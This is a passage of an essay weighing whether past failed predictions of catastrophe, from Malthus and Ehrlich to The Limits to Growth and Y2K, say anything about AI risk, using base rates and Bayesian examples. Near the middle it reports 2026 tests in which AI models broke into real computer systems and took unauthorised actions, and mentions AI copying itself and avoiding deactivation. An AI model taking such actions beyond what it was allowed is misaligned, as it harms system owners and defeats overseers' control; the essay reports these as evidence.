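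They were more careful than many of the people who cite them. They warned that nobody should rely on the timing of the peak, and that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising. Still, they took the falling welfare and education indices and the rise in the death rate in 2020 as signs of a turn. The pandemic explains the rise in the death rate, which has since come back down, and probably much of the fall in the indices. They also acknowledged that world industrial production had slowed but not started to fall, so Turner's steep fall from 2015 had not happened eight years later.

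Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, is one of the few supporters of the model to have checked the new date. Warm ran the refitted model, which put an industrial slump in 2025 or earlier, and wrote that the slump "did not occur". Car sales had held up, and cereal and meat production showed no decline up to 2023, the last year with data.

Warm blamed Covid-19 for distorting the data and refitted the model again, this time changing only the initial stock of resources. Raising it by about a fifth made the industrial curve match world motor vehicle production and moved the peak to about now. Warm admits that several resource estimates could fit equally well, depending on how many vehicles the world makes between 2026 and 2028.

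The newsletter post *Limits to Growth Update* treats this as an independent check that the 1972 book was right about the direction, though with a later and more gradual decline. But Warm adjusted the model until it matched the vehicle figures, so the match cannot also confirm the model. If supporters raise the model's assumed resources every time the slump doesn't come, no amount of growth will count as evidence against their view.

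### Why a good fit says little about collapse

Some of World3's assumptions have almost no effect until a limit is near. Mining and drilling take 5 percent of industrial capital until about half of all resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, to 60 percent when a quarter is left. Turner estimated that 76 to 91 percent of the world's fossil fuels were still in the ground in 2000, so the data he used came entirely from the period before the share starts to rise in the model.

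The simplified formula for capital growth, s(1 − f)/v − 1/L, shows why this matters. With the same round numbers as before, capital grows 4.5 percent a year when f, the share that goes into extraction, is 5 percent, and shrinks 1 percent a year when f is 60 percent. A rival model might assume that better technology keeps f at 5 percent forever. The two models produce identical curves until half the resources are gone. The first then collapses while the rival keeps growing, so we can't use data from before that point to determine which is right.

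The same is true of pollution. World3 assumes that pollution must reach 40 times its 1970 level before it shortens lives by 10 percent. By Turner's measure, pollution had not quite tripled by 2000.

Turner's best reply is that the original team based the extraction curve on evidence, such as the rising cost of finding oil in the United States. He also points to signs that oil now takes more energy to extract. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the mechanism of collapse. The case that collapse is likely should rest on extraction costs rather than on how well the population curve fits.

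Turner also defends the model against the charge that small changes overturn its results. Critics had found that changing three industrial parameters by 10 percent greatly altered the curves. When he repeated this, the collapse came later but still happened. This shows that collapse is a stable feature of World3, but not that it would happen in the real world.

Resources and pollution matter most to the outcome and are also the hardest variables to measure. World3 treats fuels and ores as a single stock, and nobody knows how large it originally was. Turner assumed that metals would never run short and counted only fossil fuels. His low estimate of those fuels fits the standard run, and his high estimate fits the comprehensive technology scenario. Herrington expressed resources as a fraction of the original stock, which gave the same curve for the standard run and the run with doubled resources.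 Those two runs differ only in their resources, so her resource measure could not distinguish them.

All three studies measure pollution by carbon dioxide, and Herrington adds discarded plastic. One of her two measures was above the model's values and the other was far below them. Unsurprisingly, the studies disagree about what would cause a collapse. Nebel and colleagues attribute it to resources, but only one of Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios ends in collapse, and in that one pollution is the cause.

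None of these studies compares World3's projections with those made by extending the trends of 1970 in a straight line. Most of the variables rose or fell smoothly for the whole period, so straight lines might have been about as accurate. Until somebody makes the comparison, we don't know how much the model's 150 equations improved its projections.

Some researchers nonetheless treat the good fit as a reason to use the model for new purposes. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, argue that the match with later data outweighs the uncertainty in World3's parameters. They added the growth of data centres, much of it for AI, to the model as an extra source of pollution. The model's pollution rose, and they took this as confirmation that World3 suits the task, but any model would respond that way to an added source of pollution.

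### The limits that turned out to be real

The case that the book was right is stronger for climate change. It reported a calculation that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 if people kept burning more fossil fuel. The 2026 essay *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, which is otherwise critical of the book, points out that the actual figure was about 370. The level in 1970 was about 325, so the calculation overstated the rise by roughly a fifth. That is good for a thirty-year forecast, and few bestsellers in 1972 discussed the subject.

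It is less clear how much credit World3 deserves. The model combines all lasting pollution into a single quantity, with no separate variable for carbon dioxide, and the forecast of 380 parts per million came from a separate calculation about the atmosphere. The Limits to Growth also warned that waste heat from power stations and engines might change the climate once it reached an appreciable fraction of the energy the Earth absorbs from the sun. Waste heat is still less than 0.02 percent of that energy. In the standard run, the most famous one, resources run out before pollution becomes the main problem. It was only later that Herrington and others interpreted the run with doubled resources as a story about climate change.

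The general point about pollution in The Limits to Growth has held up better than its details. The book warned that waste can build up for decades before anyone feels the harm, and that solving one shortage can make another problem worse. Cheap and plentiful fossil fuel averted an energy shortage but increased carbon emissions. Turner adds that carbon use per unit of output has fallen almost continuously for more than a century while total emissions kept growing, so greater efficiency was not enough by itself to reduce them.

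That makes climate change a real limit on how much carbon dioxide people can safely release. But industry does not necessarily have to stop growing, because an economy can switch to energy that releases much less carbon. Whether it can switch fast enough is a serious question, which the match between World3's curves and history does not help answer.

### How to count the book

The evidence for collapse is weaker still, and some of the people closest to the book have moved away from predicting it. In 2012 Jørgen Randers published his own forecast, made with a different model, in which the world economy stagnates around the middle of the century and then declines without collapsing. Earth4All, a new model made for the book's fiftieth anniversary, no longer centres on steep declines. In its pessimistic scenario, well-being falls gradually as climate damage and social tension grow.

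Even if no collapse comes, it will be hard to say whether the book was a false alarm. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, fitted World3 to data for 1995 to 2012. They found that the world had spent more on controlling pollution, raising crop yields and providing services than the run with doubled resources assumes. If that spending prevents a collapse, and warnings like this one led to some of it, the book would be partly a case of averted harm.

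Nobody can yet count the book as a failed or a successful prediction, because its main claim, about how growth will end, remains untested. Its curves were roughly right about population, industry and food up to 2000, which is a modest achievement, and it was right to take carbon dioxide seriously. It is too early for sceptics to list it as a failure, or for anyone else to cite it as proof that we should listen to computer models of disaster, including disasters caused by AI.

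The dated versions of the claim are easier to check, and they are doing badly. The fall in industrial output that Turner expected from 2015 did not come. The slump in the refitted model is already late, though Nebel and colleagues allowed until 2030 for the collapse. By Warm's reading, industry in the run with doubled resources peaks around 2035. If industrial output per person is still rising in 2040, all three predictions will have failed. The book's own deadline would still be about thirty years away, but its defenders could no longer say that the world is following its curves.

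## The reply that past false alarms say little about AI

Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* who say that critics misread it, or that it was partly right, are disputing one example on the sceptics' list of failed predictions. Other people don't dispute the list but question whether it is relevant to AI. Ehrlich was wrong about famine because farmers grew more food than he expected, and we can learn nothing from that about how a machine smarter than people would behave. This reply works very well against a single example, but a long list of failed warnings is harder to dismiss. How much the list should count depends on which past cases resemble AI.

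### What one failed alarm proves

The blogger Scott Alexander made this reply in 2024, after reading a Twitter thread about coffee. According to the thread, kings and queens once feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, but coffee turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. Alexander had often heard the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling. His usual answer was to ask why AI should not be like one of the dangers that proved real. (He also thought the kings had a point, since people who met in coffee houses contributed to the French Revolution.)

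He looked for a sensible principle behind the argument and considered two. One was that most technologies turn out well, but overpopulation and global cooling are not technologies. The other was that the world has never ended, but those two warnings were about mass death, which has happened many times. Without a sensible principle, he thought, the argument had the same form as claiming that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly believed that halibut were not fish.

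Alexander then noticed that people on his own side argue the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible. But Russell, too, is applying a single case of someone being wrong to AI.

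A single example can refute a claim of complete certainty, but few people make that claim, and the example does not show how likely anything is. For example, you can be confident that you will lose the lottery even though somebody wins it.

Someone who hears about the coffee panic may also think of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and conclude that fears usually come to nothing. That follows only if needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. Alexander doubts that anyone has counted both, or could. He raises the same objection to the claim that humans are prone to panic, because they are also prone to ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix.

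Finally, an example might be one small piece of evidence among many, and then it matters how the speaker found it. Alexander imagines someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If there are a hundred things an army can be good at, two evenly matched armies will each be ahead on some of them, so a partisan of either side can always find one to mention. The tanks would tell us slightly more if the speaker had picked a feature at random. Someone who searched for a failed alarm and found the one about coffee has told us almost nothing, since we already knew that failed alarms existed. By Laplace's rule, one more false alarm after the first 20 lowers the chance that the next is true only from 1/22 to 1/23, or from 4.5 to 4.3 percent.

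Alexander never found a strong version of the argument, and he ended his essay baffled that intelligent people make it. But the better sceptics use more than one example. Mueller covers a century of warnings, and Landau-Taylor explains why they keep coming. One of Alexander's readers also suggested a more sensible rule, that most threats announced by people who gain from being believed never happen. Other readers noticed a weakness in his counterexamples. He describes the Black Death and AIDS as prophecies that came true, but hardly anyone predicted either long in advance, so they show that disasters happen but not that warnings are reliable.

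### The charge of crying wolf

In early 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site used by many people who worry about AI risk, examined the accusation that such people are crying wolf. The writer found two versions of it, one about the history of technology and one about AI itself.

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo had made the historical version of the argument at a New York Times conference, saying that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world. The Forum writer looked for such people and found none. Victorian doctors did speculate that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. In 1889, New Yorkers demanded that electricity companies bury their overhead wires after one killed a repairman, John Feeks, in public view. Both groups feared local harm, and the New Yorkers' fear was justified. The Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near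 Geneva, did make some people fear for the whole planet. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly said it was safe. In none of the writer's cases did leading experts expect a new technology to wipe out humanity, as some AI experts now do.

That is a good answer to Guo, but it does not work for Bertrand Russell or Hans Morgenthau, serious thinkers who expected nuclear weapons to bring catastrophe. The writer also chose which technologies to examine and was already worried about AI, so Alexander's warning about partisans applies here too.

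The second version of the charge is that people have already raised false alarms about AI models. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist who chaired the discussion with Guo, said the public was starting to discount the warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The Forum writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had failed, and received none that qualified. Neither the 2023 letter calling for a pause nor Yudkowsky's article in Time gave a date for a disaster. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043. Critics often mention that OpenAI held back GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as too dangerous, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, and had not said that GPT-2 might kill everyone.

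The nearest thing to a failed prediction was a set of rules proposed in 2023 by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. The rules classified AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations were in a class that could threaten humanity's existence if their goals were seriously wrong, and The Future Society wanted developers to withdraw any that they could not prove trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, Llama 2-70B, without disaster. The writer thinks that limit was too low, but insists that proposing a safeguard is different from predicting a catastrophe.

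This distinction is correct, but harmless releases are still some evidence of safety. Suppose each model above the limit carried an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of 50 safe releases would then be 0.9^50, or about half a percent, so 50 safe releases would all but refute that estimate. If the risk were 1 percent per model, the chance would be 61 percent, so the same 50 releases would give little reason to reject the estimate. The record so far is therefore strong evidence against the view that the models of 2023 were very dangerous, but very weak evidence against the view that they were slightly dangerous. It is even weaker evidence about later models if the danger begins only when an AI can outwit the people who supervise it.

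A sceptic will complain that this last point lets people postpone the disaster forever. The writer partly agrees, and describes Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates as either to his credit or an enormous cop-out, depending on the reader's view. The writer also says that if no AI capable of taking power from humanity exists by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the people who warned of one raised a false alarm.

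### Which past cases resemble AI

Suppose that each year fire destroys one in 1,000 of a town's houses, one in 300 of its wooden houses, and one in 5,000 of the houses next to its fire station. The owner of a wooden house next to the fire station could use any of these three rates to estimate the chance of losing it to fire. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, we can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability may change with the classification.

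Hájek argues that this problem affects versions of the main theories of probability, including versions of the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it affected only frequentism, the theory that a probability is how often something happens within a class. Neither side in the AI debate can therefore avoid the problem by calling its number a personal judgement, because anyone who wants others to act on that number still has to explain why it is more reasonable than a different one.

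The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. In the example, that would be wooden houses next to fire stations, if there were enough of them. For AI, the narrowest class is machines more intelligent than the people who built them, and nobody has statistics on how those turn out. We therefore have to widen the class, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify in which direction.

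Alexander had already encountered this problem in an argument with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that we should go ahead with AI. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander answered that uncertainty is no reason to expect safety. He argued that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, the lack of precedents would not reassure anyone.

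He then gave two base rates for AI. Since farming began, there have been perhaps a hundred major inventions, and none has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0 percent. But a more intelligent species has arisen from one of our ancestors about a dozen times, and he claims that the new species wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk of about 100 percent. Readers of LessWrong call arguing over which base rate applies "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

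Laplace's rule makes both figures less extreme. In its general form, if s of n past cases ended in disaster, the chance for the next case is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

If AI is one more major invention, the risk is 1/102, or about 1 percent. If warnings about AI belong with, say, 20 failed predictions of doom, the risk is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. If AI is a more capable rival, the risk is 13/14, or about 93 percent.

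The last figure is much too high because it rests on a poor comparison. A species that evolves into another has not necessarily been wiped out by it, and no earlier species designed its successor or could test it first. A better comparison is with the animals that humans met as they spread around the world. Many large mammals died out, but many other animals survived.

Still, the rival class matters even to someone who thinks it probably does not apply. Take a person who gives a 45 percent weight to the class of inventions, 45 percent to the class of failed predictions and only 10 percent to the class of rivals. The combined risk is

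0.45 × 1% + 0.45 × 4.5% + 0.10 × 93% ≈ 12%

Nearly four fifths of this comes from the class the person considers least suitable. Even if we cut the figure for rivals from 93 to 30 percent, the total is still more than 5 percent. To get well below that, a sceptic has to argue that AI will not be a rival at all, for example because it will not have goals of its own. A list of failed predictions does not help with that argument.

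Starting without any reference class does not help either, because the probability then depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Alexander says that anyone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a probability of 50 percent. If the outcomes are "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not", and we treat them as equally likely, extinction gets 50 percent. If we add "AI does great harm but leaves survivors" as a separate outcome, extinction gets 33 percent. Alexander himself makes much the same objection to anyone who would list a hundred possible futures and conclude that extinction has a 1 percent chance.

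Statistics can help when there are many cases. A company that insures thousands of houses can compare its predictions for wooden houses and for houses near fire stations with the fires that happen, then correct the predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that such methods greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A first encounter with superhuman AI is an especially clear example of an individual case.

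### A worked example

Suppose we accept the sceptics' class anyway, and that none of 20 past warnings of global catastrophe came true. The base rate is then 1/22, which is the same as odds of 1 to 21. Now add some evidence about AI itself, and suppose that we would be five times as likely to see this evidence if the danger were real. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five:

1/21 × 5 = 5/21

Odds of 5 to 21 correspond to a probability of 5/26, or about 19 percent. The past record lowers the probability considerably, since someone who began at even odds would have ended at 83 percent with the same evidence. But even when every past prediction has failed, moderately strong evidence is enough to bring the probability to nearly one in five.

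The result is sensitive to how we count the past cases and how strong the new evidence is.

| Past record | Base rate | With evidence 2 times likelier if the danger is real | With evidence 5 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent false alarms | 4.5% | 8.7% | 19% |
| 20 false alarms that amount to 5 independent cases | 14% | 25% | 45% |
| 20 false alarms and 2 true ones | 12.5% | 22% | 42% |
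| 100 independent false alarms | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% |

The second row is for alarms that failed for the same reason. Russell, Toynbee and Morgenthau all feared another great war, and all three look wrong because that one war didn't happen. Counting them as three separate failures overstates what we have learned. If the 20 alarms amount to about five separate cases, the base rate triples.

Hand-picked cases are worse because we can't use them to estimate how often warnings come true. A writer who sets out to collect 20 failed predictions will find them whether the rate is 1 percent or 20 percent. In the third row, a fair search finds two correct warnings that the writer left out, which raises the base rate to 12.5 percent. No search could find a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The same objection applies to people who worry about AI and collect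 only the warnings that governments should have heeded.

Laplace's rule starts by treating every rate of true alarms as equally likely, while a standard alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent. Using the Jeffreys prior lowers the base rate after 20 false alarms from 4.5 to 2.4 percent, and the final figure from 19 to 11 percent. None of these numbers is a good estimate of AI risk, but they show that a long list of failed predictions makes the risk small enough to ignore only if the evidence about AI is also weak.

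### The sceptics' answer about experts

Much of the evidence offered for danger from AI is that experts are alarmed, and sceptics can reply that these experts' views are correlated too. Suppose one expert's alarm should multiply the odds we give to AI being dangerous by 1.5. The alarm of ten experts who reached their views independently should then multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the ten had heard the same argument from one another and believed it, their alarm should multiply the odds by little more than 1.5. Someone who counts Russell, Toynbee and Morgenthau as a single failure should apply the same standard to the 1,100 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

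The sceptics' best rejoinder draws on Landau-Taylor's history, which further weakens the evidence from expert agreement. If modern societies produce predictions of apocalypse whether or not there is any danger, the experts' agreement is no evidence of danger, and we must rely on the base rate again.

But this rejoinder weakens the sceptic's own argument. If people raise alarms regardless of the facts, the failure of past alarms shows only that global catastrophes are rare, which we could have learned just as well from periods when nobody was worried. The sceptic then has to rely on that rarity, and still has to decide whether a world with superhuman AI is the same sort of world as before. The rejoinder also doesn't affect evidence that is independent of anyone's opinion, such as a test in which an AI system does something its makers had tried to prevent.

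### How forecasters used base rates

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, recruited eleven sceptics about AI risk and eleven people concerned about it to debate the subject for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent results in forecasting competitions. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of them.

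The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

The two groups' choice of reference class explains some of their disagreement. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and some of them mentioned earlier fears about technology. The concerned group thought more about what happens to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill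 everyone, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species died out once humans had appeared, a rare case in this debate of someone changing their mind because of a base rate.

Another concerned participant noticed that the two groups also multiplied different probabilities. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied those of the steps that would have to go right for it to survive. With five independent steps at 50 percent each, the first method gives about a 3 percent chance of extinction and the second gives about a 3 percent chance of survival. The estimate therefore depends on which outcome we treat as the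 default, which is the reference class problem again.

The sceptics' forecasts were also far lower than the track record can justify by itself. Laplace's rule gives a risk of 0.12 percent only after about 830 false alarms in a row. The sceptics had other reasons, among them that killing every human is very hard, that AI would need much better robots and that people would react to the first signs of danger. These may be good reasons, but they are claims about AI and society, which people can dispute without mentioning Malthus or Ehrlich. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

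Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about the concerned group's long, theoretical arguments. One suggested that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same, so the length may not reflect on the people making the argument. Another thought this was probably true but didn't make the concerned group's case any stronger. This reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting record counted heavily against it. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 percent to 2 percent.

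Later results weaken the appeal to superforecasters' judgement, at least on AI. The sceptics came from a larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress AI later made on four tests, while domain experts gave it 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to one of those results, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

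Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters could beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. So the sceptics' habit of expecting little change is a good one in general, but it failed on AI progress. We cannot tell from the tournament who is right about extinction, because people's accuracy on the short-term questions was not clearly related to how much long-term risk they expected.

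The sceptics in the 2023 study said that a demonstration in a real system might change their minds. If METR or a similar group found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise about tenfold, to 1 percent.

The incidents of 2026 are evidence of this general kind, and no base rate drawn from past predictions includes them. In July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth case in September. The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving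 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a series of unauthorised actions that the model took there. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking in all these cases, and careless testing would produce some such incidents even if AI never threatened humanity. The incidents should therefore raise the odds of danger only moderately, but past false alarms about coffee and coal should not lower those odds at all.

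## What happened with Malthus, Ehrlich and Y2K

Sceptics usually cite *The Limits to Growth* alongside Malthus, Ehrlich and the Y2K bug. The more alike these cases are, the better evidence they are about the next prediction, but they differ. Malthus described a law that he believed had always held, and Ehrlich announced a famine for a particular decade. With Y2K, engineers warned of a computer fault and then spent years repairing it, so it isn't obvious that the prediction failed.

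### Malthus's law of population

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus supposed that population doubles every 25 years if nothing checks it, while farmers can at best add a fixed amount to the food supply in the same time. If both start at 1, population grows 1, 2, 4, 8 and food grows 1, 2, 3, 4. After 225 years, population would be 512 and food only 10. Malthus concluded that hunger, disease and other misery must hold population down long before then.

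Malthus predicted that ordinary people could never stay much above subsistence for long. If farming improved, more children would survive, and the larger population would soon be as poor as the smaller one had been. He set no deadline, because he thought this was already happening and always had been.

Malthus's theory describes the world before industry only in part, according to ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay by a historian of Rome. In Europe, wages tended to fall as population grew, and they often rose after the Black Death had killed much of the workforce. But the plague spread more because of trade routes and crowded cities than because of hunger. Mills, draft animals, trade and new farming methods also raised output, and population grew so slowly that the gain could last for centuries. Even when food per person fell back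 to its old level, fewer people had to farm, so more could make other things. A family with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct lived better than one in a thatched mud hut, even if both ate 3,000 calories a day.

Malthus's law stopped holding once societies industrialized. If food output grows at a rate f and population at a rate n, food per person grows at roughly f − n. Malthus's argument depends on n rising whenever people eat better, until it matches f and food per person stops growing. But in every society that has grown rich and educated so far, n has eventually fallen because parents had fewer children. Death rates fall before birth rates do, so population grows very fast for a few generations first. Malthus was writing in Britain just as that fast growth began, and ACOUP argues that he mistook a temporary stage for a permanent rule.

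World population has grown about eightfold since 1798, from roughly 1 billion to 8.2 billion, and food output has grown by more than that. Malthus's series allowed food to grow tenfold in this time, so he was not far wrong about farming. His worst mistake was to assume that people with enough to eat would keep having many children. World3 does not assume this, because parents in the model want fewer children as incomes rise. The failure of Malthus's law is therefore no reason to reject *The Limits to Growth*.

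### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich did set a date for mass starvation. *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne, opens "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." It then predicts that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs", as quoted in *The bomb that fizzled* (Wein, 2026). Kovarik adds that the Ehrlichs thought India was doomed and that England "will not exist in the year 2000".

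In 1970 Ehrlich went further and forecast that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would soon be starving to death, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t*. Fewer than 50 million people a year were then dying of all causes, so starvation alone would have had to kill at least twice that many.

Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia in the 1970s killed a few million people in total by most estimates, roughly a hundredth of what Ehrlich had predicted. The worst famine of the 1980s, again in Ethiopia, killed up to a million. Estimates for North Korea in the 1990s run from several hundred thousand to more than two million, and the Somali famine of 2011 killed about a quarter of a million. The deadliest famine of the century killed tens of millions in China between 1959 and 1961, but it ended years before Ehrlich's book came out.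 Chronic hunger kills many more people than famine does, and a defender could add those deaths, but Ehrlich had predicted that the world's death rate would rise, and it fell.

The Green Revolution was the main reason famine did not occur on the scale Ehrlich predicted. Governments and research institutes supplied poor countries with high-yielding wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery. Norman Borlaug, who led much of this work, partly agreed with Ehrlich. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he called the new crops a temporary reprieve and said that population control was also essential.

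So Ehrlich may have been right about the danger, and the new crops may have averted it. His book did not prompt their adoption, because India was already importing the new wheat seed in bulk by 1966. Earlier warnings, such as the 1948 bestsellers by William Vogt and Henry Fairfield Osborn, may have encouraged people to fund the research. But Ehrlich's prediction was still wrong, because he had said that crash programmes would not help. He is a very good example of an expert who was far too confident, but a weaker example of a false alarm in the strict sense, since nobody knows how many people would have starved without the new crops.

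Ehrlich never withdrew the warning. In 2009 he called the book "way too optimistic", saying it had underrated problems such as climate change and toxic pollution. That replaces a prediction about famine in the 1970s with a different, undated one. In *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*, a later Stanford Woods Institute conversation, he said only that he would now emphasize some things in the book differently. He added that a scientist who still believes exactly what he said fifty years ago must work in a pretty dull field.

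When Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, people disagreed about how much his prediction of famines should count against him. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) praises his research on butterflies and on how species evolve together, and mentions that he predicted "dire consequences" without adding that the famines did not come. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credits him with alerting the public to the possible problems of overpopulation, but thinks his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. Wein blames him for hubris and for ignoring human inventiveness.

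The argument revived after 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading scientific journal, published a tribute to Ehrlich. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, objected on 1 December, and Demsas followed two days later. Demsas complained that the tribute calls Ehrlich a visionary, spends one paragraph on his most influential book and puts "failed predictions" in quotation marks. PNAS had published similar tributes to Stephen Hawking and Daniel Kahneman. Demsas notes that in 2025 physicists confirmed Hawking's 1971 prediction about merging black holes, and that most of Kahneman's classic experiments on how people weigh risk have held up. A journal can reasonably honour Ehrlich for his biology, but Demsas is right to object to the quotation marks, because his prediction clearly failed.

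### The two-digit year

GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress, explained in 1998 that early programmers left the century out of dates because computer memory was expensive. In 1992, Mary Bandar, who was born in 1888, was invited to join an infant class. A program that subtracted two-digit years would calculate her age as 92 − 88 = 4, which would be correct for a child born in 1988. From 2000, such mistakes would affect almost everybody. For example, the program would calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 00 − 60 = −60.

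Bandar's story comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017). Martyn Thomas, who ran Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years, describes related faults. Some personal computers reset themselves to 1980 when the century changed. Some programmers knew that years ending in 00 are usually not leap years but forgot that 2000 was an exception. Others had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file.

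None of these faults was hard to fix once someone had found it. Programmers could rewrite every date with four digits or use a cheaper method called windowing, which treats 00 to 19, for instance, as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. But large organisations had millions of lines of old, poorly documented code and a fixed deadline. Software often fails, but this time many unrelated systems might fail on the same night.

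Official forecasts were serious but vague. In 1998 GAO saw a high risk of severe disruption to critical services, including grounded flights and power cuts. That June, Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's Y2K committee, said he didn't know whether to expect a bump in the road or a devastating world recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Others predicted "the end of the world as we know it" so often that the phrase was shortened to TEOTWAWKI.

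The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that the share of critical federal systems able to handle the new dates rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent in December 1999.

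Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. The Pentagon could not process data from some of its intelligence satellites for a few days, which Thomas blames on a faulty repair. Wind-shear warning systems stopped working at eight US sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. US health insurers received more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if the customer had rented a film for a hundred years.

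The worst case Thomas describes took much longer to notice. In January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. Because age affects the risk of Down's syndrome, more than 150 women received wrong test results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody found the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

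### Averted disaster or overstated danger?

People who worked on the repairs say the repairs prevented a disaster. Their best evidence comes from tests before 2000. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers forward to 1 January 2000, they shut down the reactor. Chrysler did the same at a car factory in 1997, and the security system would not let anybody in or out. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. A government minister told Parliament in January 2000 that the agency that paid welfare benefits could not have kept paying them without the repairs (Hansard, 2000).

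The economist John Quiggin predicted in 1999 that little would happen. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, because people who did little to prepare also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated months before the deadline that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British body advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem. So did many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries, and they reopened in January with hardly any trouble.

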